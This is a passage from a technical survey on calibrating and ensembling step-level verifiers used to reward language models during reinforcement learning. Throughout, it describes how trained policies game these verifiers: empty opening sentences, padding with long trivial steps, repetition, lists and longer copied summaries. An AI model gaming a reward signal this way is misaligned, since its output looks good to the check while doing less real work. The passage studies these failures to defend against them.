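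If a step's score is 0.80, but the labeling policy succeeds 70% of the time and the current policy 45%, the score overstates the current policy's chance of success by 0.35. The verifier's error accounts for 0.10 of this, and the change of policy accounts for the other 0.25.

To isolate the verifier's error, Qiao and colleagues tested their verifier on problems whose success rates came from the same kind of policy as its training labels. The errors centered on zero for new problems from a source included in training, but were much larger for a geometry collection left out of training.

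The labeling rule can also introduce error. *Math-Shepherd*'s hard labels mark a step as good if any sampled completion from it succeeds. A verifier that learned these labels perfectly would score a prefix with a 10% chance of success at about 0.57, which is 0.47 too high even before the policy changes. *SCAN* (2025) uses the same rule.

During training, the second part of the error changes as the policy changes, even if the verifier is frozen. When the policy starts out weaker than the labeling policy, scores are too high. As the policy improves, this error shrinks and may change sign. If the policy then degenerates, its chance of success drops and the same scores become too high again. This error is largest for early steps and is zero once the final answer is written, because there is nothing left to generate.

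A verifier that judges whether a step is correct avoids this problem, because a step's correctness doesn't depend on which policy continues from it. But the verifier can still become less accurate when the policy starts writing steps unlike those in the verifier's training data.

A correction fitted before training therefore becomes less accurate as training proceeds. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the same warning for whole-answer reward models, whose scores drift as the policy improves. The obvious remedy is to refit. *C-GRPO* (2026), a GRPO variant with thresholds set from calibration data, bounds how far out of date those thresholds can become. The bound grows with the square root of the number of updates between refits, while the work of refitting falls in inverse proportion to that number. Waiting four times as long thus doubles the bound and cuts the work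 by three quarters. The derivation assumes that the policy changes smoothly and is penalized for drifting from a reference model, so the bound may not apply to a sudden collapse.

Refitting can take a lot of compute. Park and colleagues calibrated their verifier for each policy with 500 problems, eight solutions per problem and eight continuations from every step. If each solution has 20 steps, that is 640,000 continuations, compared with a few hundred responses in a typical training update.

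### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling needs much less data because it fits a single number. It converts a score $p$ to its logit, $z=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, divides by a temperature $T$, and converts back:

$$p_T=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}.$$

Developers choose the $T$ that gives the smallest prediction error on held-out data. A temperature above 1 pulls every score toward 0.5. For example, setting $T=2$ replaces the odds $p/(1-p)$ with their square root, so a score of 0.95 (odds of 19 to 1) falls to 0.81.

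Temperature scaling cannot move a score across 0.5. If a verifier gives 0.95 to steps that succeed 5% of the time, scaling can at best lower their scores to just above 0.5. It also cannot change a score that the verifier's software has rounded to exactly 1.00, because the logit of 1 is infinite.

Temperature scaling also preserves the order of individual scores. If a wrong step scores 0.95 and a right one 0.70, they become 0.81 and 0.60 at $T=2$, and the wrong step still ranks higher. An empty sentence that had the highest score still has it after scaling. Best-of-N selection by the last or lowest step score therefore picks the same answer with or without scaling.

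Sums behave differently. Take two solutions of two steps each:

| | Step scores | Sum | Step scores at T = 2 | Sum at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution 1 | 0.75, 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.63, 0.63 | 1.27 |
| Solution 2 | 0.99, 0.50 | 1.49 | 0.91, 0.50 | 1.41 |

Solution 1 has the higher sum before scaling but the lower sum afterward. If these two responses form a group and each sum is the reward for the whole response, their leave-one-out advantages change from 0.01 and −0.01 to −0.14 and 0.14. Under GRPO, the advantages change from 1 and −1 to −1 and 1, which fully reverses the update.

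The reversal can be a mistake even when $T=2$ is the right correction. If each score estimates the chance of success, the last one already takes the whole solution into account, and it is higher for solution 1 both before the correction (0.75 against 0.50) and after it (0.63 against 0.50). The correction makes the scores more accurate, but their sum is now higher for the worse solution. Under Delta or the minimum, each return that depends on the verifier equals a single step score, so the correction doesn't change the order of returns.

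Calibration can also increase how much padding adds to the return under the plain sum. The one-word steps in the early PPO experiment scored only 0.12 to 0.20, but at $T=2$ they would score 0.27 to 0.33. With Clip, scaling the scores without changing the threshold would penalize good steps. At $\eta=0.9$, a step with a raw score of 0.95 gets no penalty before scaling and a penalty of 0.09 after it.

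### Quantile regression

Park and colleagues wanted a correction that could differ from one prefix to another. They fine-tuned a small part of the verifier to predict three quantiles of the success rate: 10%, 50% and 90%. For a quantile level $\beta$, an observed success rate $\tilde p$ and a prediction $\hat r$, the loss is

$$\beta\max(0,\tilde p-\hat r)+(1-\beta)\max(0,\hat r-\tilde p).$$

At $\beta=0.1$, the loss penalizes an overestimate nine times as much as an underestimate of the same size, so about 10% of success rates fall below the prediction. Such a low quantile could serve as a cautious reward. The calibrated score is the 50% quantile, or median.

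The calibration problems came from the MATH training set. The tests used 500 other MATH problems (MATH500) and 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, which are harder than anything in the calibration data. The verifier was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which also rewarded the empty sentence in *Reward Under Attack*. The table gives results for three of the six policies.

| Policy | Problems | Brier before | Brier after | ECE before | ECE after |
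|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | MATH500 | 0.241 | 0.069 | 0.279 | 0.094 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | MATH500 | 0.101 | 0.082 | 0.098 | 0.086 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | MATH500 | 0.148 | 0.083 | 0.110 | 0.086 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AIME | 0.194 | 0.003 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | AIME | 0.289 | 0.072 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | AIME | 0.414 | 0.069 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

Brier score and ECE improved for all six policies on both sets. The result of 0.003 for Llama-3.2-1B on AIME is the least informative, because that model solves only about 0.4% of these problems and a verifier that scored every step zero would do about as well. When Park and colleagues weighted all bins equally, the calibration error rose slightly for two policies on MATH500.

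Before calibration, nearly all of the error on AIME was overestimation. Some of it probably arose because a step score can measure either whether the step is correct or how likely the policy is to succeed from there. The Qwen verifier is meant to find errors, so it should give a correct first step on an AIME problem a high score even if the policy will almost never finish the solution. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested the same verifier against human labels of step correctness. After a simple calibration fitted on 100 labeled solutions, its ECE was only 0.012. Much of the effect of quantile regression here may therefore come from converting a correctness score into an estimate of one particular policy's chance of success.

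A verifier that estimates the chance of success should also be less vulnerable to empty replies, but no one seems to have tested this in training.

Park and colleagues compared quantile regression with temperature scaling, but published the results only as plots. They also tried isotonic regression, which fits any non-decreasing curve from raw scores to success rates, and histogram binning, which replaces each score with the average success rate in its bin. These simple methods often helped with weak policies on MATH500, where most scores were too high, but usually failed on AIME. Quantile regression had lower errors.

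Qiao and colleagues later ran the same comparison on problems with images. They fitted all four methods to one calibration set and tested them on four benchmarks. The best-of-16 column shows accuracy when the verifier chooses among 16 finished answers by average step score.

| Method | Brier score | ECE | Best-of-16 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.260 | 0.290 | 54.47 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.237 | 0.280 | 55.09 |
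| Histogram binning | 0.279 | 0.297 | 54.36 |
| Quantile regression | 0.167 | 0.187 | 56.01 |

Quantile regression was clearly better calibrated, but chose the right answer only 1.5 percentage points more often than temperature scaling. (Their own method, which reweights an ensemble, did better still.)

In their own best-of-N experiments, Park and colleagues used calibration to decide how many answers to sample. If each answer is right with probability $p$, the number needed to get at least one right answer with probability $C$ is

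$$N=\frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)},$$

rounded up. With $C=0.99$, a problem needs 7 answers if $p=0.5$ and 44 if $p=0.1$. Park and colleagues used the 10% quantile for $p$ and allowed at most 64 answers.

On MATH500, R1-Qwen-7B got 75.6% right with one answer and 86.4% with the best of 64. The calibrated rule reached 85.7% with 31% as many samples as the best of 64. Without calibration, the verifier overestimated the chance of success so much that the rule sampled barely more than one answer per problem, and accuracy stayed at 75.7%. On AIME, the calibrated rule used at least 91% of the samples for every policy. Its accuracy was higher than that of always sampling 64 answers for three policies and lower for three, but one AIME problem is worth 1.7 points.

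These experiments still used the original, uncalibrated scores to pick the final answer, so the savings show that calibrated scores better predict how hard a problem is. They are not evidence that calibrated scores are better at telling good reasoning from bad, which matters more for a policy update.

### Conditional optimal transport

Quantile regression predicts each quantile separately, so the predicted 40% quantile can end up below the 30% one. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) prevents this with optimal transport, which rearranges one distribution into another with the least total movement. For numbers on a line, with movement measured by squared distance, the best arrangement matches values in order from lowest to highest. The resulting map never decreases, so a higher quantile can't fall below a lower one.

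The map is conditional because it depends on the verifier's hidden state, which represents the problem and the steps so far. Two prefixes with the same raw score can therefore get different calibrated scores, as with quantile regression. One trained model gives every quantile, and the calibrated score is their average.

Ma and colleagues fitted the map to data they built with Park's procedure, again using 500 MATH problems. They compared it with the raw scores and with their own version of quantile regression, in which they trained only a linear layer on the hidden states. They did not test temperature scaling. The table shows the average change in Brier score over six policies, where a negative number is an improvement.

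| Verifier | Problems | Optimal transport | Quantile regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | MATH | −43.6% | −24.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | AIME | −65.9% | −46.9% |
| ReasonEval-7B | MATH | −18.0% | −21.4% |
| ReasonEval-7B | AIME | −43.8% | −36.3% |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | MATH | −5.8% | +15.8% |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | AIME | +52.2% | +62.4% |

The MATH figures include problems that the methods had trained on, so AIME is the better test. Optimal transport greatly improved the Qwen verifier's calibration on AIME, but the scores were still far too high, with an ECE between 0.30 and 0.42 for five of the six policies. These numbers can't be compared with those of Park and colleagues, because the two papers report different Brier scores even for the raw verifier on AIME with R1-Qwen-7B (0.72 and 0.41).

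With the Math-Shepherd verifier, both methods made the scores on AIME much worse. For R1-Qwen-7B, optimal transport raised the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.47. On MATH, most of this verifier's error for that policy was underestimation, so the fitted map probably learned to raise its scores. On AIME, the raw scores were already too high, and raising them further added to the error. A policy in training could cause a similar failure if it moved toward steps the calibration data did not cover.

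The best-of-N experiments again used calibrated scores to set the number of answers to sample and raw scores to choose among them. With optimal transport calibration, accuracy rose smoothly as more samples were allowed, and the strongest policies came close to their best accuracy on MATH500 with about a tenth of the maximum number of samples. When raw scores set the number instead, it stayed small and nearly the same whatever the target, and accuracy barely changed.

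### Calibrated rewards in training

Park et al., Ma et al. and Qiao et al. did not train policies on their calibrated scores. Agnihotri and Kapoor wrote in November 2026 that they knew of no calibrated process verifier that anyone had used for training.

Agnihotri and Kapoor's own experiment comes closest, although its main reward is for whole answers. A judge model with about 26 billion parameters estimated the probability that a final answer was right, without seeing the reference answer. They calibrated this estimate with Platt scaling, which multiplies the logit by one fitted number and adds another. The added number can move scores across 0.5, which temperature scaling can't do, but single scores again keep their order. They fitted both numbers to 1,024 answers from four other models, then kept them fixed while training Qwen3-1.7B for 100 updates. They used the Dr. GRPO variant, which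 doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the size of the calibrated probabilities affected the gradient.

Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for training on the reference answers and 72.8% for random rewards. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy throughout, with no sign of exploitation.

This is good evidence that a frozen calibration can hold for 100 updates, but weak evidence that calibration caused the improvement, because no run used the same judge without calibration. The fitted correction was small, lowering a score of 0.90 to about 0.85. The run was also shorter than some of the PURE runs, which lasted more than 250 updates before they collapsed.

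A good fit on the calibration answers does not guarantee a good fit on the answers the policy produces during training. A second judge took its probability from the language model's next-token predictions. After the same calibration procedure, the two judges had similar errors on the calibration answers (ECE of 0.048 and 0.062), but their errors on the policy's own answers during training were 0.074 and 0.141. The policy trained with the second judge reached 75.5%, which differs from the result with the first judge by an amount within the noise of a single run.

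The frozen calibration was less accurate on hard problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor also trained the policy for 50 updates on 1,758 problems that it had solved in at most three of eight attempts. The reward in this run also gave partial credit for the share of steps before the first error. The judge's average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were right. MATH500 accuracy reached 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for training on the reference answers, and this difference was again within the noise.

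This overconfidence more likely comes from a lower share of correct answers than from a change of policy in the sense of Qiao and colleagues, which can't explain it because a finished answer has no continuation. About 36% of the calibration answers were right. If that share fell to 17% and nothing else changed, an answer with a calibrated score of 0.50 should have about a 27% chance of being right. The slight underconfidence in the main run fits this explanation, because the policy there was right much more than 36% of the time. Agnihotri and Kapoor propose recalibrating on about 100 labeled answers to hard problems, but have not yet tested this in training.

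## Ensembles and what verifier disagreement measures

An ensemble might detect when the policy starts to write steps that the calibration data did not cover, which a calibration fitted before training cannot do. The ensemble scores each step with several verifiers, and where their scores differ widely, most of them must be wrong. But verifiers can also agree and all be wrong, so how well an ensemble protects a policy update depends on how often its members make the same mistake.

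### How to build an ensemble

Suppose $M$ verifiers give one step the scores $r_1,\dots,r_M$. A developer can use their mean $\bar r$ as the step score and their standard deviation as the measure of ensemble disagreement:

$$u=\sqrt{\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(r_m-\bar r)^2}.$$

Here are invented scores from five verifiers that estimate the chance of success.

| Step | Five scores | Mean | Disagreement | True chance |
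|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.52, 0.48, 0.51, 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.016 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.95, 0.90, 0.30, 0.85, 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.95, 0.96, 0.94, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.007 | 0.10 |

The verifiers all give step A about a 50% chance of success. The outcome is uncertain, but more training data would not change the score, so low disagreement is correct. Their scores for step B conflict, which is a sign of epistemic uncertainty. On step C, all five verifiers make the same error, and disagreement is the lowest in the table.

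Ensemble members differ only if something in their training differs. The simplest method is to train separate models with different random seeds, which change the starting weights and the order of the data. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten whole-answer reward models trained on the same data still gave different rewards to the same responses. Developers can also give each member a different part of the data, or start each one from a separately pretrained language model, though separate pretraining takes far more compute.

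A design that needs less compute runs the text through one large network, the backbone, and attaches several small output networks, or heads, that each produce a score. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a process verifier this way in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*. Because the heads share features and labels, training tends to make them alike. Duan and colleagues counter this by starting each head from different random weights and adding a penalty for moving away from those weights. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes the same penalty for reward models that score whole answers.

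Whole-answer reward models usually learn from comparisons between two answers, so adding a constant to every reward for a prompt leaves the training loss unchanged. Two ensemble members can therefore differ by a constant that doesn't reflect any disagreement about which answer is better. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by pulling the rewards in each pair toward zero. A process verifier that learns probabilities from labeled steps doesn't need this correction.

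A generative verifier, which critiques solutions in writing, can also act as an ensemble if it writes several critiques of the same text. These critiques come from one set of weights, so they differ only through random sampling. Their disagreement measures how much the verifier's judgment varies, not how much it has yet to learn.

### Where members disagree

The argument for using disagreement in training assumes that verifiers disagree more where they have less training data, and that a policy exploiting a verifier writes steps that this data covers poorly. If so, exploited steps should show high disagreement, and lowering their scores should stop the policy from learning them.

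There is good evidence that disagreement often shows where more data would help. Duan and colleagues used it to choose which of 100,000 solutions to label. They kept a solution if, on any step up to the first predicted error, the heads' mean score was between 0.05 and 0.95 or the standard deviation of their scores exceeded 0.005. With half the labels, their verifier was as good at finding the first wrong step as one trained on all of them (an F1 score of 0.673). Either test alone worked less well than both together, so disagreement provided information that the mean score did not.

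However, their best threshold of 0.005 is tiny. Heads on a shared backbone can disagree so little that subtracting a few standard deviations from a score of 0.95 would barely change it. Disagreement also has causes other than sparse data. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), which studies grid worlds and control tasks, also names conflicting learning signals. Noisy Monte Carlo labels could similarly cause disagreement in an ensemble of process verifiers.

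The more serious problem is that ensemble members can agree where training data is sparse, because they can all extrapolate in the same direction. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles estimated uncertainty well near the boundary between classes but underestimated it far from the training data.

For step scores, the limit at 1 makes this worse. Suppose two heads have learned to score a step higher when it has more of some feature, such as formal notation. One multiplies the feature by 0.9 and the other by 1.1, and each converts the result to a probability. When the feature is 0.5, the scores are 0.611 and 0.634. When it is 5, well beyond the training data, they are 0.989 and 0.996. The gap before conversion has grown tenfold, but the gap between the scores has shrunk from 0.023 to 0.007. A policy that pushes scores toward 1 therefore makes disagreement nearly vanish,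 whatever the members have learned.

### Where exploited steps lie

Some exploited steps lie outside the verifier's training data, such as the repetitive responses that ended one of the PURE runs. Others are ordinary text. For example, the Qwen verifier rewarded an empty opening sentence, and many worked solutions begin with a similar one. Such sentences probably lie well inside the training data, and every member of an ensemble would score them high.

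Bad labels also produce errors where data is plentiful. *Math-Shepherd*'s hard labels, for example, overrate weak prefixes. Every verifier trained on them would learn the same overestimate, and more data would only make the verifiers agree more closely.

### Errors that every member shares

Each member's error is the sum $b+d_m$, where $b$ is common to all members and $d_m$ is specific to member $m$. Averaging the scores shrinks the individual part but leaves $b$ unchanged. The standard deviation depends only on the differences between scores, so $b$ cancels.

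Suppose each ensemble member's errors have a standard deviation of 0.20 across steps, and 90% of the variance is common to all members. The members then typically disagree by about 0.06 on a step, but their mean is typically off by about 0.19, whether there are five members or a thousand.

Training also makes shared errors more important than they look beforehand. If one of five members overrates some kind of step by 0.5, the mean rises by only 0.1 and the disagreement is visible. If all five do, the mean rises by the full 0.5 and the error adds no disagreement. Training therefore most strongly rewards the errors that an ensemble can't detect. A test on ordinary solutions, where shared errors may be rare, would overestimate how well the ensemble protects against errors during training.

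### Seeds and pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much diversity different seeds provide, using reward models that score whole answers. They pretrained five T5 models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the seed. They fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that stay faithful to a source.

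The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data like their training data, but they diverged on the outputs that selection favored. On the first two tasks, two models with different pretraining picked different winners from 16 finished answers more than half the time. Models that shared their pretraining were more likely to overrate the same answers, and this gap remained with larger models. During reinforcement learning on Reddit summaries, the models' rankings of the policy's outputs agreed less and less, especially when the penalty for drifting from the starting policy was weak. This supports the idea that optimization leads to outputs on which the models disagree more, at least for some errors.

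Ensembles of five reward models gave better results than single models, and they helped more when their members differed in pretraining than when they differed in fine-tuning. In one test, the largest models were used to select among finished Reddit summaries, and a still larger reward model compared each selected summary with one from the starting policy. It scored the selected summary higher 90% of the time for ensembles with different pretraining, 87.3% for ensembles with different fine-tuning, and 85.3% for a single model. In reinforcement learning, the larger model's reward sometimes fell while the training objective rose. This happened most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles whose members differed in pretraining.

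Simply averaging the members' scores usually worked as well as, or better than, lowering the reward when members disagreed. Much of the benefit therefore came from averaging out individual errors, which works even if disagreement does not identify the bad answers.

Some exploits worked against every ensemble. About 8% of the assistant answers in the preference data contained lists, but after training against the ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers did. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. The policy trained for faithfulness wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, since a summary with fewer claims is less likely to contradict its source. On that task, ensembles helped little, and varying the members' pretraining was hardly better than varying their fine-tuning. Similarly, an empty sentence in a mathematical solution satisfies every member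 because it contains no errors.

Verifiers with different training objectives might share fewer errors than verifiers with different seeds. Tiwari and colleagues suggest combining verifiers with complementary strengths, because Skywork led the policy to write elaborate flawed solutions while Qwen led it to write nothing of substance, but they did not test a combination. In principle, each verifier could catch the exploit that the other misses, since Qwen is better at finding added errors and Skywork should not give an empty opening a high chance of success on a hard problem.

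But one of these verifiers measures correctness and the other measures the chance of success, so even if both were perfect, they would disagree about a sound first step on a hard problem. Penalizing their disagreement would discourage sound steps on hard problems, where the policy most needs to learn.

### BayesianPRM

Qiao and colleagues designed BayesianPRM to get more from an ensemble than a plain average. Their process verifier has 20 heads on InternVL3-8B, a model that reads images as well as text. To keep the heads different, they pair each trainable head $g_m$ with a random network $f_m$ that never changes. From the backbone's hidden state $z$, head $m$ computes

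$$r_m=\sigma\big(g_m(z)+10\,f_m(z)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ converts a number to a probability. Where there is plenty of data, $g_m$ can learn to cancel the random part. Elsewhere, some of the random part should remain, so the heads should disagree.

They train the heads on 80% of a dataset that records how many of 16 continuations from each prefix succeeded. On the other 20%, they train a belief network, which sees the hidden state and all 20 scores and gives each head a weight $\alpha_m$. Its objective favors heads that make the observed count likely. If $K$ of $N$ continuations succeed, head $m$ has the log-likelihood

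$$\ell_m=K\log r_m+(N-K)\log(1-r_m),$$

leaving out a constant. The network learns weights that maximize the average of $\ell_m$ minus $\beta_1$ times their divergence from equal weights. For a known count, the best weights are proportional to $e^{\ell_m/\beta_1}$. A small $\beta_1$ concentrates the weight on the most reliable heads, and a large one keeps the weights nearly equal. New prefixes have no counts, so the network has to predict the weights from the text and the scores.

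The final stage shifts weight toward low scores:

$$\alpha_m'\propto\alpha_m\,e^{-r_m/\beta_2},\qquad r=\sum_m\alpha_m'\,r_m.$$

Qiao and colleagues set both $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ to 0.05. If two equally reliable heads give 0.90 and 0.70, the lower score gets 98% of the weight and the combined score is 0.704, compared with a plain mean of 0.80. If they give 0.95 and 0.94, the combined score is 0.9445, almost the same as the mean. If every head gives 0.95, the combined score is 0.95 for any $\beta_2$. For small differences, the reduction from the mean is roughly the variance of the heads' scores divided by $\beta_2$.

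Qiao and colleagues intend this stage to correct the overestimates that arise when the verifier's labels come from a strong policy's continuations but a weaker policy uses the verifier. However, the formula does not depend on which policy is in use. Heads trained on the same labels share the overestimate, so their disagreement does not measure it. The shift may still cancel some of the overestimate on average, because it always lowers scores.

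Across four benchmarks of problems with images, the average Brier score fell from 0.2090 with a standard process verifier to 0.1731. The positive Brier score, which counts only overestimates, fell from 0.1945 to 0.1476. The next table shows how often each verifier chose a correct answer from 16 finished answers, averaged over the same benchmarks.

| Verifier | Best-of-16 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard verifier | 54.96 |
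| Plain average of 20 heads | 55.35 |
| Reliability weights only | 55.74 |
| Shift toward low scores only | 55.87 |
| Both stages | 56.50 |

Removing either stage lowered accuracy on all four benchmarks and worsened calibration on MathVision, the one benchmark where Qiao and colleagues checked it. The differences are small, though, and the full method's standard deviation across training seeds was 0.5 to 1.1 points on individual benchmarks. With another policy, Qwen3-VL-8B, the gain over the standard verifier was 0.81 points instead of 1.54.

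The fixed random networks seem to matter at least as much as the weighting. When Qiao and colleagues cut the networks' strength from 10 to 0.1, accuracy fell to 55.19%, close to the standard verifier's. Going from 20 heads to 100 added only 0.07 points, so adding heads helped much less than making them more diverse.

A separate comparison suggests how much the source of the labels matters. In the main experiment, older InternVL models wrote the continuations. When Qiao and colleagues instead trained the belief network on continuations from InternVL3-8B, the policy under test, the Brier score was 0.1231. If the labels explain the difference, they improved the score by 0.050, more than the 0.036 that BayesianPRM gained over the standard verifier in the main experiment. Accuracy barely changed, at 56.75%.

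All these tests involve choosing among finished answers, not training a policy. Best-of-16 selection optimizes only weakly against a verifier. By a bound that Eisenstein and colleagues use, the KL divergence of the selected answers from the original policy is at most $\log 16-15/16\approx1.8$, and their reinforcement learning runs reached much larger divergences. A policy trained on BayesianPRM's scores could also learn, over many updates, to produce steps that all 20 heads overrate.

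### Voting over critiques

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CAPO*, did train policies with a form of ensemble. Their verifier is a general-purpose model with 70 or 72 billion parameters, which reads a solution next to a reference solution and lists the wrong steps. It writes four critiques of each response, and a voting rule decides which steps to penalize. Each token then gets the reward

$$R_t=2v-f_t,$$

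where $v$ is 1 if the final answer passes an outcome check and $f_t$ is 1 if the token belongs to a penalized step. Xie and colleagues normalize these rewards over all tokens in the group, as in GRPO. A right answer with a faulty step gets 1 on that step, still more than any token in a wrong answer.

The table shows percent accuracy averaged across three mathematics benchmarks for the two smaller policies and across four for the two larger ones. The greedy rule uses only one critique.

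| Rule | A step is penalized if | Llama-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome check only | never | 13.4 | 28.8 | 21.6 | 31.2 |
| Greedy | the critique flags it | 13.9 | 29.9 | 20.6 | 34.4 |
| Intersection | all four flag it | 15.7 | 30.5 | 22.0 | 33.7 |
| Majority | at least two flag it | 13.9 | 30.1 | 23.7 | 34.8 |
| Union | any of them flags it | 14.0 | – | – | 35.0 |
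| Average | any flags it (penalty scaled by share of votes) | 14.2 | – | – | 34.2 |

On Qwen2.5-7B, adding a single critique to the outcome check gained 3.2 points, and majority voting added only 0.4 more. Voting mattered more for the Llama models, but no rule was best for all four policies. Much of the majority rule's lead on Llama-3-3B comes from AMC 2023, which has only 40 problems.

Intersection is strict about the evidence for an error, but it penalizes the fewest steps, so it is the most lenient rule toward the policy. Xie and colleagues call it the strict rule and suggest that small models benefit from strictness. Suppose each critique independently catches a real error 70% of the time and wrongly flags a sound step 10% of the time. Intersection then penalizes 24% of real errors and almost no sound steps, majority penalizes 92% of real errors and 5% of sound steps, and union penalizes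 99% and 34%. If caution means withholding reward when in doubt, union is the cautious rule, and it did little for the smallest policy. Small policies may have learned better with fewer false penalties.

These percentages also assume that the critiques err independently. If the verifier never detects some kind of error, all four critiques miss it and the error passes under every voting rule.

Voting can't penalize padding that contains no errors either. When Xie and colleagues raised the process penalty from 1 to 5 on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the policy learned to write long, simple, correct steps. Responses grew longer and the reward per token rose, while accuracy fell. At the usual penalty, the outcome check outweighs this incentive, so the check probably provides much of the stability in the main results. Xie and colleagues report each policy's best performance, which doesn't show whether voting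 delays a later decline.

### Cost and cheaper substitutes

Ten separate reward models take up about 90 GB of storage in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*. During reinforcement learning, every model in the ensemble also has to score every response at every update. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, argue that this makes ensembles impractical for large models. Low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights on a shared model, save memory, but each adapter still needs its own pass over the text. Repeated critiques take even more computation. For 16 responses to a problem, *CAPO* needs 64 critiques from a verifier with about 70 billion parameters.

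Ensembles of heads on a shared backbone avoid most of this overhead. BayesianPRM has only 0.48% more parameters than the standard verifier, and one pass through the backbone serves all 20 heads, but the heads share every weakness in the backbone's features. A short survey in *UMM-RM* (2025) cites one comparison in which ensembles of adapters resisted exploitation better than ensembles of linear heads. The survey also covers averaging the weights of several reward models into one, which takes less compute to run than an ensemble but leaves no disagreement to measure.

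A single verifier can also estimate its own uncertainty. Li and colleagues train one to output a score and a measure of that score's reliability. In the comparison by Qiao and colleagues, this verifier reached a best-of-16 accuracy of 55.65%, slightly above the plain average of 20 heads, but its scores were less well calibrated than the standard verifier's.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues instead measure how far a response lies from the reward model's training data. They take the embedding $e$, the list of numbers that the model's last layer computes for a response, and define the uncertainty as

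$$U=b\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1}e},\qquad M=\lambda I+\sum_i e_i e_i^\top,$$

where the sum runs over the training responses and $b$ and $\lambda$ are constants. Suppose embeddings have two coordinates, $\lambda=1$, and the training data consists of 99 responses at (1, 0). Then $M$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. A new response at (1, 0) has an uncertainty of $0.1b$, while one at (0, 1), a direction absent from the data, has an uncertainty of $b$. Developers can compute $M^{-1}$ once before training, so each new response costs little.

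In a synthetic test with known true rewards, this measure tracked the gap between the true reward and the reward model's estimate. The method was built for whole-answer reward models, and its theory assumes an infinitely wide network. For step scores, its one clear advantage over ensemble disagreement is that it can flag an unfamiliar step even when every head would score it 0.99. It would not flag errors caused by bad labels on familiar steps, and, like an ensemble, it would assign low uncertainty to an empty opening sentence.

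## Lower-confidence-bound rewards

The simplest cautious reward is a lower confidence bound (LCB), which is the score minus a multiple of its estimated uncertainty. The true value should rarely fall below this bound. The LCB protects a policy update from overrated steps only if those steps have high uncertainty. This is less likely when scores lie between 0 and 1, because the maximum possible uncertainty shrinks as a score approaches 1.

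### Rules for combining scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of turning several reward models' scores into one reward: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance. They scored whole answers, but the same rules work for a single step scored by several verifiers. Other versions subtract a multiple of the standard deviation or take a low quantile of the scores. (The minimum here is over the verifiers' scores for one step, whereas PURE takes the minimum over the steps of a solution.)

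Suppose five verifiers score three steps. Step A gets 0.95 from four of them and 0.20 from the fifth. Step B gets 0.70 from all five. Step C is wrong but gets 0.95 from all five.

| Rule | Step A | Step B | Step C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Mean − 1 × standard deviation | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 0.755 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
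| 10% quantile | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 25% quantile | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

(The standard deviation of step A is 0.30 if the squared deviations are divided by five, as Coste and colleagues do. Dividing by four, as in the earlier formula for ensemble disagreement, gives 0.34.)

The mean ranks A above B, and subtracting one standard deviation reverses the order. The reversal is an improvement only if the fifth verifier has detected a real error in A, rather than wrongly given a sound step a low score. No rule lowers the score of step C, because the verifiers agree. Coste and colleagues note that taking the minimum prevents overoptimization as long as at least one ensemble member does not overestimate the reward, but every member overestimates it on step C.

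The variance rule barely changes step A. The variance of numbers between 0 and 1 never exceeds 0.25, so $\lambda=0.5$ can lower a step score by at most 0.125. Coste and colleagues found that $\lambda=0.5$ worked best for selecting among finished answers, but their rewards were not confined to the range from 0 to 1.

The two quantiles lead to opposite judgments of step A, so a quantile of only five scores is fragile. A verifier trained by quantile regression, such as Park and colleagues', avoids this by predicting the 10% quantile directly. The minimum has no $\lambda$ to set, but it becomes stricter as the ensemble grows. If the members' errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of five scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of twenty is 1.87 below.

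Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive most of these rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary who may shift probability toward the lower scores but pays a cost for doing so, equal to $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the original distribution. With $M$ equally weighted scores $r_m$, the worst case is

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\left(\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}e^{-r_m/\beta}\right).$$

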